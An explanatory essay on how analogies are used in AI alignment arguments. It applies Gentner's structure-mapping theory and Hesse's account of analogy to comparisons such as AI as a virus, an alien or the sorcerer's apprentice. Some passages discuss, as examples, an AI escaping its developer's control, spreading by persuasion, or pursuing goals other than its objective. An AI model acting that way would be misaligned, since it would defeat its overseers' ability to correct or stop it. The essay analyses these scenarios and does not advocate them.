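# Specifying which relations carry over in analogies about AI alignment

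## Comparisons used to argue about AI, and what they leave open

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its builders and users intend. Much of the debate concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so people on every side compare them to more familiar things, such as alien species, nuclear weapons, corporations, or humans as a product of evolution. Each comparison holds in some respects and fails in others, and speakers seldom say which respects they mean. The psychologist Dedre Gentner and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse each worked out a way to state what someone claims by drawing an analogy. Using their methods might turn a loose comparison into a testable claim.

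### How developers train a model

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Developers choose an objective, which is a score computed from the model's output. If a lower score is better, they call it the loss. A training program runs the model on some examples, computes the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Each round replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is a small step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. The developers stop after a very large number of rounds. Deployment begins when they put the trained model to use, often on inputs that differ from anything in training.

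Developers choose the objective and the data, and training produces the model's behaviour without anyone writing down what it should do in each situation. This can fail in two ways. The objective may only roughly match what people want, since people can rarely state that precisely enough for a computer to score it. A trained model may also come to pursue something other than the objective, even though it scored well throughout training, which researchers call inner misalignment.

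The objective in the main stage of training a language model is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, a computer scientist uses figures for GPT-3 to examine how much this objective reveals about the resulting model. A version with 13 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.97, and the full version reached 1.73. A loss of L amounts to giving the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L), so the probability rose only from about 14% to 17.7%, while accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% to 94.2%. The blogger objects to the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined for systems that stitch words together by probability and without reference to meaning. The blogger accepts the phrase as a literally true description of what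 training rewards, but it misleads as a description of what the larger model can do.

### The comparisons in circulation

Matthew Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), a post that its readers debated at length, opens with ten comparisons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likened building superior AI to inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared AI to nuclear weapons because everybody would lose if AI took over, as they would in a nuclear war. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, compared predicting future AI to working out how octopuses will think when only their ancestor, the sea snail, is available to study. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared AI to corporations, which consist of people but often pursue something other than an average of those people's goals. The philosopher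 Joe Carlsmith compared it to an engineered virus, where "if it gets out, it gets harder and harder to contain".

Such comparisons are still in use. Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), was announced with questions that refer to nuclear weapons, pandemics and evolution. The general public makes its own comparisons, and *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected people's metaphors to find out how they perceive AI.

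The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written by Matthijs Maas in 2023, is a much larger catalogue, with 55 analogies. Maas sorted them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an agent, an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) or its side effects (a pollutant). He also noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. "Alien" draws attention to inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception; "product" to procurement and safety regulations; and "agent" to incentives and incomplete contracts. Maas did not set out to settle which features of an alien or a product an AI system has, and his notes do not cover this.

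Three terms help describe what is missing. The *source* of an analogy is the better-known case it draws on. The *target* is the less-known case the speaker wants to say something about. The *mapping* is the full list of which items in the source correspond to which items in the target.

In Carlsmith's comparison, the source is an engineered virus and the target is an AI system. The sentence that Barnett quotes gives part of the mapping. The virus corresponds to the AI, its escape to the AI's getting out of its developer's control, and the containment of an outbreak to whatever people would then do to stop the AI. The host, which a virus needs to reproduce, has no specified counterpart. It might be a computer that can run a copy of the model, a company that has come to depend on the model, or a person whom the model persuades. A large model that needs specialised chips can spread to only a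 limited number of places. An AI that spreads by making itself useful can reach many more, and the people who would have to contain it may not want to.

### Illustrating, suggesting research, supporting a conclusion

People use analogies for different purposes, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. A teacher may only want to make an idea understandable. For example, comparing software to a virus can help someone who has never considered that software might be impossible to recall once it is released. The teacher has succeeded if the listener understands the idea, whether or not they accept it as true.

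A researcher may use an analogy to find something worth testing. The blogger at Windows on Theory holds that human learning is a better metaphor for deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, than statistical learning is. Human pupils usually start with easy lessons and move on to hard ones, so if the metaphor holds, models should benefit greatly from curriculum learning, in which developers order training examples from easy to hard. As of 2023 the blogger had yet to see a convincing demonstration of this benefit but still stood by the metaphor. That is reasonable when a metaphor is used to generate hypotheses, since some can fail as long as enough are good, but the same reasoning would be a poor defence of an argument that relied on the metaphor.

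Finally, an advocate may use an analogy to argue that because the source has some feature, the target has it too or deserves the same treatment. Maas describes how lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, with very different consequences for whether international humanitarian law permits these weapons.

The sentence "AI is like an engineered virus" can be used to illustrate a point, raise research questions, or argue for a policy. A teacher can use it to illustrate that some problems are far easier to handle before release than after. Researchers can use it to raise questions, such as whether a model can copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, how quickly it could do so, and what a quarantine would consist of. The answers might well be reassuring, and the analogy would still have been useful. A witness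 before a legislative committee can use the same sentence to demand biosafety-style containment before developers train a model at all. That argument requires that AI systems can reproduce without their operators' help, that the copies spread faster than defenders can remove them, and that the precautions that work on pathogens have counterparts that work on software. A speaker challenged on any of these points can always claim that the comparison was only an illustration.

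### Barnett's complaint

Something close to that retreat bothers Barnett. He thinks that people offer analogies as arguments, or let an audience take them that way, and so leave the audience with "the false impression of a specific, credible model of AI" when nobody has one. A model here is an account of how a thing works that is detailed enough to predict what it will do. He believes this happens whatever the speaker intends. In the post he offers this only as his impression, though psychologists have run experiments on whether comparisons create beliefs.

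Barnett also distinguishes showing that something is possible from showing that it is likely. Human evolution may show that inner misalignment is logically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that inner misalignment is probable, and weaker still if the speaker chose the example for its imagery. He asks why one of Cotra's comparisons uses a hand-raised chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. Anyone estimating the probability should look for every comparable case, including the reassuring ones, and see how often the bad outcome occurs.

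Barnett also accuses people who worry about AI risk of a double standard, because they readily criticise the comparison of AI with Google Maps but don't apply the same rigour to comparisons with aliens and chimpanzees. He agrees with Cotra's objection to the Google Maps comparison, which is that programmers thought about what Google Maps should look like and wrote code to make it so, whereas nobody produces modern AI systems that way. He thinks people should use analogies only to explain ideas, and argue for their positions from evidence and detailed models.

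The distinction between possible and likely seems right, regardless of where AI is heading. The advice to argue without analogies is harder to follow, as some of his readers quickly pointed out.

### The replies

Barnett described the future he expected as AI matches and then slightly exceeds human intelligence, so that readers could compare expectations. AIs would be "born directly into our society", speak human languages fluently because they were trained on human data, and fill roles shaped for humans. Oversight would grow as their effects grew. He called this a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends".

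David Manheim answered in a comment on 15 January 2024 that this was reasoning by analogy with extra steps. He argued that the extrapolation gave no explicit mechanism or concrete predictions, so it rested on informal intuition, which is full of metaphor. Even the word "straightforward" implies that a straight line is a safer guess than a curve or a jump. Another commenter thought the passage read like a description of human children, and that an unannounced comparison is worse than an open one because readers may mistake it for a technical argument. Barnett replied that he had presented the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not as an argument.

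Even given Manheim's point, extrapolating from current models has a firmer basis than comparing AI to aliens, because today's systems exist, people can measure them, and future systems will probably descend from them. But an extrapolation still has a source (current models), a target (later, more capable ones) and a set of features that the speaker expects to persist. Someone who expects models to stay helpful as their capability rises steeply should explain why helpfulness would not change too. One participant in the discussion went further and said that the comparison with current models most needs watching, because it seems so natural that people forget to check it.

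A different objection came from a commenter who argued that critics attack the thing AI is compared to and miss the point the speaker was making. Future AI resembles aliens, domesticated animals and present-day language models in some ways and differs greatly from them in others, so whether a comparison misleads depends on what the speaker wants to establish. The commenter recalled a remark that likened language models to mattresses. Replying that one can sleep on a mattress but not on a language model would not refute the speaker's point. The commenter also complained that Barnett had presented his ten quotations without context, so nobody could tell whether the original uses were good or bad.

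Barnett agreed with much of this, but said he had met more resistance when he compared AI to domesticated animals than he thought an alien comparison would get. He suspected that "alien" calls up beings with no shared history and no shared concepts, whether or not the speaker means to claim either. The two positions are compatible, because judging an analogy by its point works when the speaker has stated the point, and listeners often have to guess the point of a passing remark in an interview. Chris Leong, another commenter, proposed that writers pair each analogy with a plausible rival and say where between the two they think AI lies. This would make it harder to choose only the favorable comparison, but adding a second vague comparison would not clarify the first.

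Maas writes that in some sense an analogy "cannot be 'wrong,'" only more tenuous, or less suitable for some purpose. That is fair if the speaker says only that AI is like something else, since any two things are alike in some way. But plaintiffs in one set of lawsuits he describes made a more specific claim. They sued the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, calling these programs sophisticated collage tools, and said the models contain compressed copies of the training images, which correspond to the cut-out pictures in a collage. Critics answered that the models store no such copies, and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Whether the models store copies is a factual question that engineers can settle by examining them.

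Nobody could yet do the same for comparisons of AI to an octopus, an alien or a virus. It remains an open question what a speaker must write down before such a comparison can turn out to be wrong.

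## How structure-mapping theory reads a comparison

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) sets out a psychological theory of how people get from the words of an analogy, such as "An electric battery is like a reservoir", to its meaning. This comparison works because both things store energy and release it to power something else. Their differences in size, shape, colour and substance don't weaken it, and learning that both tend to be cylindrical wouldn't strengthen it. Gentner therefore rejected the idea that people judge an analogy by how many features the two things share. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

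Gentner's theory describes how people interpret analogies, not how they should argue. But its rules are explicit enough that a speaker can apply them on paper to find out what a comparison commits them to.

### Attributes, relations and systems of relations

An attribute is a property of a single thing. Gentner writes it as a predicate with one argument (the item in brackets), as in LARGE(x). A relation holds between two or more things, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation holds between statements. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x's collision with y causes y to strike z.

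People interpret an analogy by pairing objects in the source with objects in the target, discarding the objects' attributes, and trying to carry over the relations between the source objects. Gentner expects people to prefer relations that higher-order relations connect into a system, a preference she calls systematicity.

Her main example is the comparison of a hydrogen atom to the solar system. The sun is yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. The sun is also more massive than a planet and hotter than a planet. These two relations have the same form, yet people carry over only the one about mass. The reason is that mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and orbital motion:

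F = G · m_sun · m_planet / R² = m_planet · a_planet = m_sun · a_sun

Here F is the gravitational force, G is a constant, R is the distance between the two bodies, m is mass and a is acceleration towards the other body. Changing one quantity affects the others. If the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature does not appear in the equations. Physicists can write equations of the same form for the atom, with electric charges replacing the masses in the expression for the force. The lighter electron still moves around the heavier nucleus.

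Gentner distinguishes analogy from literal similarity, where two things share most of their attributes as well as their relations. Extrapolating from current AI models to later ones, as Barnett did, relies on something close to literal similarity. Such matches are easy to notice, but Gentner thinks they are poor guides to causal principles because so much overlaps that nobody can tell which shared features matter. Someone who extrapolates can therefore be right without knowing what the prediction depends on, though this does not make an alien a better guide to future AI than a current model is.

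### Rules for pairing items

Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate the remaining rules with a short analogy: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." In the notation above, the source is CHASE(Fido, Fluffy) and the target is CHASE(Fluffy, Squeaky).

A reader who matches Fido chasing Fluffy with Fluffy chasing Squeaky must also match the chasers, Fido with Fluffy, and the chased animals, Fluffy with Squeaky. Under this rule, called parallel connectivity, if two statements correspond, the items that fill the same places in them must correspond too. The one-to-one rule allows each item at most one counterpart, so the reader cannot also match Fluffy in the first chase with Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same animal.

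Comparing AI to an engineered virus can break the one-to-one rule, because the virus's host has several possible counterparts. A speaker who switches between them in a single argument has used several mappings and may have taken the convenient part of each.

The relations must have the same meaning, though not necessarily the same wording. In "Fido raced around after Fluffy. Likewise, Mary repeatedly texted Fred", a reader can redescribe both events as pursuing. A shared word is not enough to make two relations match. Both a virus and a model can "escape", one from a laboratory and the other from its developer's control, but someone who relies on the match should say what the two escapes have in common.

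Now suppose that Fluffy hid because Fido chased her. A reader who accepts the analogy would guess that Squeaky hid too. This guess is a candidate inference, a statement true of the source that the mapping projects onto the target, where it may be false. Pairing items also helps readers notice alignable differences, which are differences between things in the same role. For example, if Fido is a dog and Fluffy is a cat, the two chasers belong to different species.

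### Water flow and heat flow

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a computer program, usually known as SME. One of their examples explains heat by comparing it to water. In the source, water flows from a beaker through a pipe to a vial. In the target, heat flows from hot coffee through a metal bar to an ice cube. The learner knows why the water flows but not why the heat does, so the program receives these descriptions:

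| Water (source) | Heat (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER[PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)] | GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)] |
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE[the pressure difference, the flow of water] | |
| GREATER[DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)] | |
| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

In the first stage, SME finds local matches by pairing statements that have the same predicate and then pairing their arguments, without checking whether the pairs are compatible with one another. Pressure, diameter and temperature are quantities, and SME can match different quantities if the statements containing them match. So it matches the temperature difference with both the pressure difference and the diameter difference. It also pairs water with heat, because both flow, and water with coffee, because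 both are liquids.

In the second stage, SME collects the local matches into clusters that obey parallel connectivity and the one-to-one rule, then scores each cluster. One cluster contains the pressure difference and the flow, another the diameter difference, and a third the match between liquids. In Gentner and Forbus's version of the example, the cluster with pressure and flow scores 0.98, and the others score 0.02 and 0.0004. A report version of *The Structure-Mapping Engine* shows an early run on a different scale, with 5.99 for pressure and flow, 3.94 for diameter, and 2.44 for the liquids and their flat tops.

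In the third stage, SME starts with the best cluster and adds any others that fit. None fits here, because the diameter cluster would reuse the temperature difference, which is already paired, and the liquid cluster would pair water with coffee when water is already paired with heat. The final mapping pairs the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, water with heat, the pipe with the bar, and pressure with temperature.

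The statement that the pressure difference causes the water to flow still has no counterpart. Both of its arguments do, so SME substitutes them and produces the candidate inference that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. SME does not infer that the coffee has a larger diameter than the ice cube, because the diameters in the source have no connection to the flow. Falkenhainer and colleagues note that diameter could matter if the target were instead two objects of equal mass that store different amounts of heat, because a container's width affects how much it holds.

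### Why deeper clusters score higher

SME gives each match some initial support, and each match passes 80% of its support down to the matches between its arguments. When a match receives support a and b from two sources, SME combines them into 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). A mapping's score is the sum of the support for its matches.

Suppose that three pairs of statements match, and each match starts with a score of 0.5, the figure in one of the paper's sample rules. If the statements are unconnected, the matches total 1.5, not counting the objects the statements mention. If instead the first statement contains the second, and the second contains the third, the first match still has 0.5. It passes 0.4 to the second, which rises to 0.70, and the second passes 0.56 to the third, which rises to 0.78. The same three matches now total 1.98.

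The same mechanism affects how matches between objects score. In the early run on water and heat, the match between beaker and coffee scored 0.93, because the beaker appears in the statements about pressure, diameter and flow. The match between pipe and bar, which appear only in the statements about flow, scored 0.63.

Gentner and Markman (1997) justify the preference for depth by observing that people have little interest in analogies that capture a series of coincidences, however many there are. A connected system of relations lets them make predictions. A comparison can still have more than one good interpretation. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version of SME that therefore returns up to three mappings by default, provided that each scores within 20% of the best. Someone who says "AI is like evolution"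 or "AI is like a virus" may have any of several mappings in mind.

### The sorcerer's apprentice

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made a comparison that people concerned about AI risk still discuss. He recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and the broom is about to drown him when the master returns. Wiener also warned about machines that plan wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what people want for their country, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice national survival. *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a LessWrong post, quotes both passages.

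Wiener did not write out a mapping, but the war-game machine can serve as the target for one:

| Fable (source) | War-game machine (target) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WOODEN(broom), YOUNG(boy) | | Dropped, as attributes |
| OLDER-THAN(master, boy) | | Dropped, as a relation with no link to the rest |
| SETS-TASK(boy, broom, order) | SETS-TASK(planners, machine, victory rules) | Matched |
| OMITS(order, boy's safety) | OMITS(victory rules, national survival) | Matched |
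| FOLLOWS(broom, order) | FOLLOWS(machine, victory rules) | Matched |
| UNABLE-TO-STOP(boy, broom) | | Candidate inference |
| ENDANGERS(broom, boy's safety) | | Candidate inference |
| CAUSE[the four statements from SETS-TASK to UNABLE-TO-STOP, ENDANGERS] | | Candidate inference |

The causal statement links the parts of the fable, so Gentner's rules favour carrying over everything connected to it. The resulting claim is that a machine following rules that omit national survival will endanger it, because the planners cannot stop the machine.

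A critic could accept all three matched lines and still argue that the planners will be able to stop the machine. If the machine only recommends a war plan, they can read the plan and refuse to carry it out. The subtitle of Wiener's article suggests the reply that learning machines may develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Planners who cannot keep up with a machine may fail to intervene in time. But in the usual telling of the fable, the boy cannot stop the broom because he does not know the right spell. This alignable difference matters in practice, because the remedy for a missing spell is a better off switch, while the remedy for a machine that is too fast is a delay between its decisions and their effects.

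The master also poses a difficulty, because he ends the danger when he returns but has no counterpart in the target. SME handles such gaps by adding a placeholder to the target, which one can read as "something like the master". For an AI system, this might be a government that can shut down data centres or an engineer with the authority to cut the power. There might also be nobody in that role, in which case the outcome could be worse than in the fable. Anyone who uses the comparison should say which they expect.

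### Someone has to write the descriptions

A person chose what to put in the tables above, so the matching is less mechanical than it looks. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that this undermines programs like SME. In their view, people build a description of a situation while they look for the analogy, so no separate "representation module" could supply finished descriptions. They also suspected that researchers had designed SME's inputs with the desired analogies in mind. The water example contains only one relation that could mislead the program and a couple of attributes, and a description with a hundred irrelevant facts would be a much harder test.

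Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998), defending a single mapping process that works the same way on any subject. This view is compatible with any process for producing the descriptions. In a 2017 article, Forbus and colleagues accepted part of the criticism, listing hand-coded descriptions among the limitations of most work in the field, including some of their own. Gentner and Forbus report that for the past two decades SME has mostly worked on descriptions produced by other systems, for example from language or drawings. One model that combines SME with a program for interpreting sketches scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's matrices, a visual test of reasoning. So SME's success does not depend on someone tailoring each input by hand, although someone still chooses the vocabulary the other system uses in its descriptions.

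*Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* argues that the two sides were explaining different things. Structure-mapping theory covers what people do with descriptions they already have, while Hofstadter's theory also covers how people form those descriptions. This seems right about the psychological dispute, but it is little help to someone evaluating an argument about AI, because the person who describes the two cases usually already has a conclusion in mind.

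Suppose a speaker describing the fable replaces FOLLOWS(broom, order) with WANTS(broom, water). The broom now has a goal of its own, and the comparison becomes a warning about inner misalignment. Both descriptions fit the story, but they call for different remedies. Better instructions would have saved the boy from an obedient broom, and might not have stopped one that wanted to carry water. Structure-mapping theory gives no way to choose between the two descriptions, but writing them down at least shows an opponent which relation to dispute.

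### The purpose of the comparison

Gentner's rules don't refer to the purpose of the analogy. Gentner's encyclopedia article *Analogy* (2025) describes an early alternative from Keith Holyoak, who studied how people use analogies to solve problems. He defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal", and on his account the goal guides the mapping itself.

Holyoak and Paul Thagard later proposed three constraints, which *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) summarises. The mapping should be one-to-one and complete, the paired items should be similar in meaning, and the purpose of the analogy should determine which parts matter most. Holyoak and Thagard weigh these constraints against each other, so a mapping can violate one if it does well enough on the others. For example, it may pair one item with several, which SME would forbid.

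Gentner and Markman answer that people often understand a comparison before they know what it is for. A reader can probably make sense of "Philosophy is language idling" without any context. They also allow a person's goals to influence the mapping indirectly, by affecting how the person first describes the two cases. The 2017 version of SME goes further and lets a larger task constrain the matches. Gentner's encyclopedia article includes relevance to the goal, if there is one, among the criteria for evaluating an analogy. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when purpose enters the process.

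In arguments about AI, whether the speaker states their purpose matters more than when purpose enters. An engineer writing an objective cares about what the boy's order omitted, while a legislator deciding whether to require an off switch cares about why the boy could not stop the broom. Both can use the same mapping, but they need evidence for different lines of it. If neither states the conclusion they want to draw, a reader cannot tell which lines each argument depends on.

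### A coherent mapping can be false

A high score from SME is not evidence that the inference is true. Falkenhainer and colleagues state that the score does not measure validity or usefulness, and that the numerical support has nothing to do with the probability of any fact about the source or the target. Gentner made the same distinction in 1983. A reader can understand "Man bites dog" without finding it plausible, and should likewise be able to work out what an analogy implies before deciding whether to believe it.

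Comparing heat to water supports the true inference that a temperature difference makes heat flow, but it has also misled people. Because water is a substance, people who took the comparison further concluded that a substance must flow when heat does. They called it caloric, and it does not exist. Forbus and colleagues use caloric as an example of the placeholders that SME adds to a target.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a method that produces new inferences will also produce false ones, and that someone has to check each inference separately. The astronomer Johannes Kepler, whose work Gentner and Markman discuss, checked his inferences well. He thought that some power from the sun moved the planets, and he compared it to light, which also crosses empty space and weakens as it spreads out. Light can be eclipsed, so he asked whether the sun's power could be too. He decided that it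 could not, and concluded that the power was different from light. He also compared a planet to a ferryman steering across a river. He worked on this idea for decades but was never satisfied with it, because planets would have had to sense where to steer.

Kepler's checks are harder to copy when the target is an AI system that nobody has built. High scores for stories are also suspect because a storyteller arranges events so that one leads to the next and nothing important happens by accident. A fable therefore tends to have the deep causal structure that scores well on systematicity. Real accidents often involve coincidences and irrelevant details, and would score worse. The fable of the apprentice can help people see which assumptions to examine, but it provides no evidence that planners will be unable to stop a machine. It is a question for philosophers of science whether a likeness can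 ever provide such evidence. One of them, Hesse, separated the known likenesses between two cases from the features that remain open.

### Mappings drawn up by language models

Writing out a mapping takes effort, and reviews from 2025 give mixed evidence about whether a language model could do it reliably. In her encyclopedia article, Gentner describes a 2023 study by Webb and colleagues in which GPT-3 did quite well on analogy problems that people also attempted. Because the model might have found the answers in its training data, Lewis and Mitchell ran a test in 2024 with similar problems that were not in that data. Both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did substantially worse than people. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

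The problems are also much simpler than Wiener's comparison. In one kind that Petersen and colleagues discuss, "abc" becomes "abd" and the solver must change "lmn" in the same way. Most people would answer "lmo", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but "lmd" is also valid if the rule is to replace the last letter with d. Other popular tests ask for word forms, such as "trying" from "try". Someone can apply that pattern to an invented verb like "zoop" without knowing what it means. Success on such tests is weak evidence that a model can find the causal structure of a fable and a war game. Petersen and colleagues are concerned that language software relies heavily on similarity between individual items, although analogies require it to understand relations.

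Gentner and Forbus wrote in December 2025 that it is still an open question whether generative AI can process analogies without a symbolic program such as SME. It could be useful to combine the two, with a language model proposing descriptions of the source and the target, and SME finding the mapping and listing its candidate inferences. SME would reliably enforce the one-to-one rule and parallel connectivity. A person would still have to decide whether "the broom follows its order" is a fair description of how a trained AI system behaves.

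## Known likenesses, known differences and open questions

A mapping lists which items correspond, but its notation does not distinguish established matches from guesses. Mary Hesse addressed this in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963; philosophers often cite the 1966 edition). For each feature of the source, she asked what people already know about its counterpart in the target.

The features fall into three groups. The positive analogy consists of accepted likenesses. The negative analogy consists of accepted differences, where either the source or the target has a feature the other lacks. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share. An argument from analogy is an attempt to show that the target shares one of these neutral features, called the hypothetical analogy.

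Hesse set this out in a table with one column for each domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the table with the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 suggestion that other planets might support life. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Earth supports life, and the table leaves that entry open for Mars. Horizontal relations, such as the likeness between Earth's moon and the moons of Mars, run across the table. Vertical relations run down a column and connect Earth's orbit, sunlight and moon with life on Earth. Reid was right about the horizontal relations but knew very little about the vertical ones. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because of that kind of ignorance, while the logician Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little.

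### Which terms are Keynes's

In his chapter on argument by analogy in *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) defines only the positive and negative analogies, although the Encyclopedia credits him with the names of all four. He distinguishes the known part of each from the total, which complete knowledge would reveal. Hesse added the neutral analogy, which covers part of the gap between Keynes's known and total analogies. She also introduced the horizontal and vertical relations, but the philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, traces her account as a whole back to Keynes.

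Keynes also used the negative analogy to judge how well a set of examined cases supports a general rule. Suppose someone has eaten many eggs and expects the next one to taste the same. If all the eggs came from one farm, something about the farm might explain the taste. Eggs from other farms help to exclude that explanation, so differences among the examined cases strengthen the rule. In Hesse's table, by contrast, the differences are between the source and the target, and they may be a reason to doubt the conclusion. Several comparisons therefore support a claim about AI better when their sources differ greatly from one another, provided that each source resembles AI in the respect that matters.

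Keynes also proves that a broader conclusion needs more support. If φ is the condition and f₁ and f₂ are two features, then:

P(all φ have f₁ and f₂) = P(all φ have f₁) × P(all φ with f₁ have f₂)

Adding a second feature to a claim can never make it more probable, because both features must then carry over. The philosopher David Hume, who used eggs as an example, expected the same taste from each one but claimed nothing about nourishment. Someone who infers from one comparison that AI will be strange, hostile and impossible to control has made three claims, and evidence that it will be strange may do little to support the other two.

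### Billiard balls and gas molecules

Hesse's main example is the model of a gas as a large number of tiny billiard balls. A version of her table might look like this, with the third column describing what physicists knew in about 1860:

| Billiard balls (source) | Gas molecules (target) | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Have mass and velocity | Have mass and velocity | Positive |
| Push on a cushion when they hit it | Push on the container's wall when they hit it | Positive |
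| Have colours | Have no colour | Negative |
| Lose some energy in each collision | Lose none on average | Negative |
| Travel a distance between collisions that depends on their size and number | ? | Neutral |
| Carry energy only by moving from place to place, if they don't spin | ? | Neutral |

*Models in Science* uses mass, velocity and colour in the same way, and describes how the model leads to a theory. The vertical relation is the one between collisions and pressure. A ball of mass m and speed v that bounces straight between two walls a distance L apart changes its momentum by 2mv at each hit. It returns to the same wall every 2L/v, so it pushes on that wall with an average force of mv²/L. For N balls moving at this speed in every direction in a volume V, the pressure p is:

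p = Nmv² / 3V

Halving the volume without changing the speed of the balls doubles the pressure. Gases at constant temperature behave this way, so the model explains a law that experimenters already knew. Colour doesn't appear in the equation, so the model works even though molecules have no colour.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked on the neutral items. In 1860 he wrote that nobody could measure the size of the particles or the distance between them. He proposed to work out the laws of motion for "small, hard, and perfectly elastic spheres" and see whether they matched the properties of gases. He expected that friction inside a gas, heat conduction and the mixing of two gases would show how far a particle travels between collisions.

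The model implies, surprisingly, that friction in a gas should not depend on its density. A denser gas has more molecules to carry momentum from one layer to the next, but each molecule travels less far before it hits another, and the two effects cancel. Maxwell later measured the friction and found that it did not depend on density over a wide range of pressures, which moved the item about travel between collisions into the positive analogy.

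The item about energy, however, turned out to be a difference for air. A gas of smooth spheres that carry energy only by travelling would need 5/3 (about 1.67) times as much heat to warm by one degree at constant pressure as at constant volume. For air the ratio is about 1.4, because its molecules also carry energy by rotating. Physicists moved this item into the negative analogy and kept the rest of the model.

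Hesse thought models are essential for predicting phenomena that a theory does not yet cover. On her account, a model is useful for research because of its neutral items, which are the only ones that can still surprise someone.

### Three conditions for an acceptable argument

An accurate table can still give no support to the hypothetical analogy. Hesse therefore set three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports and criticises.

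The first condition, material analogy, requires the horizontal relations to include observable similarities. People noticed that echoes and reflections were alike, for example, long before anyone had a theory of sound or light. In Hesse's comparison of sound and light, as Gentner describes it, loudness corresponds to brightness and pitch to colour. Hesse contrasted material analogy with formal analogy, where two domains merely obey laws of the same mathematical form. For example, the voltage difference along a wire is the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe is the flow rate times a constant.

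An analogy can support a reasonable guess without any observable similarity in Hesse's sense. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so a mathematician might guess, correctly, that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Physicists have also made important discoveries by starting from formal analogies. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss a comparison between AI and something else just because the two look nothing alike.

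Under the causal condition, the vertical relations in the source must be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense", and there must be no compelling prior reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. This excludes arguments that rest only on shared features. But it also excludes the argument about boxes, since a square's shape does not cause its area to be large in the way that heat causes water to boil. *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind* (Nappo, 2021) argues that non-causal analogies are a separate class that Hesse's classification misses, and gives historical examples from physics, biology and economics.

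The third condition is that nobody has shown the target to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. Hesse did not define "essential", but she suggested that it means closely causally connected to the known positive analogy. Her example was the comparison of heat to a fluid, which she judged unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved as it flows. But that discovery invalidates only arguments that add up quantities of heat as if they were water. We can still infer that a temperature difference makes heat flow. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn, so nobody can call it essential before the speaker has stated that conclusion.

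### Franklin and the lightning

Benjamin Franklin's comparison of lightning with electricity is the best-known counterexample to the causal condition. On 7 November 1749 he noted twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" that experimenters produced by rubbing glass. Both gave light of the same colour, moved swiftly in a crooked direction, passed through metals, and made a crack or noise. Both could exist in water or ice, tear apart the bodies they passed through, kill animals, melt metals, set fire to inflammable substances, and leave a sulphurous smell.

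He then noted that points attract the electrical fluid, a property nobody had observed in lightning. Since the two agreed wherever he could compare them, he asked whether they would probably agree in this too, and called for an experiment to find out.

In Hesse's terms, Franklin had twelve items in the positive analogy and one hypothetical analogy. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve items and the attraction to points, so his argument fails the causal condition, but it still seems good. A defender of Hesse could reply that one substance with a fixed set of powers would explain all the items, and that Franklin was relying on a cause he could not yet describe. That is plausible, but it weakens the condition considerably, because a suspected common cause is much easier to find than a known one.

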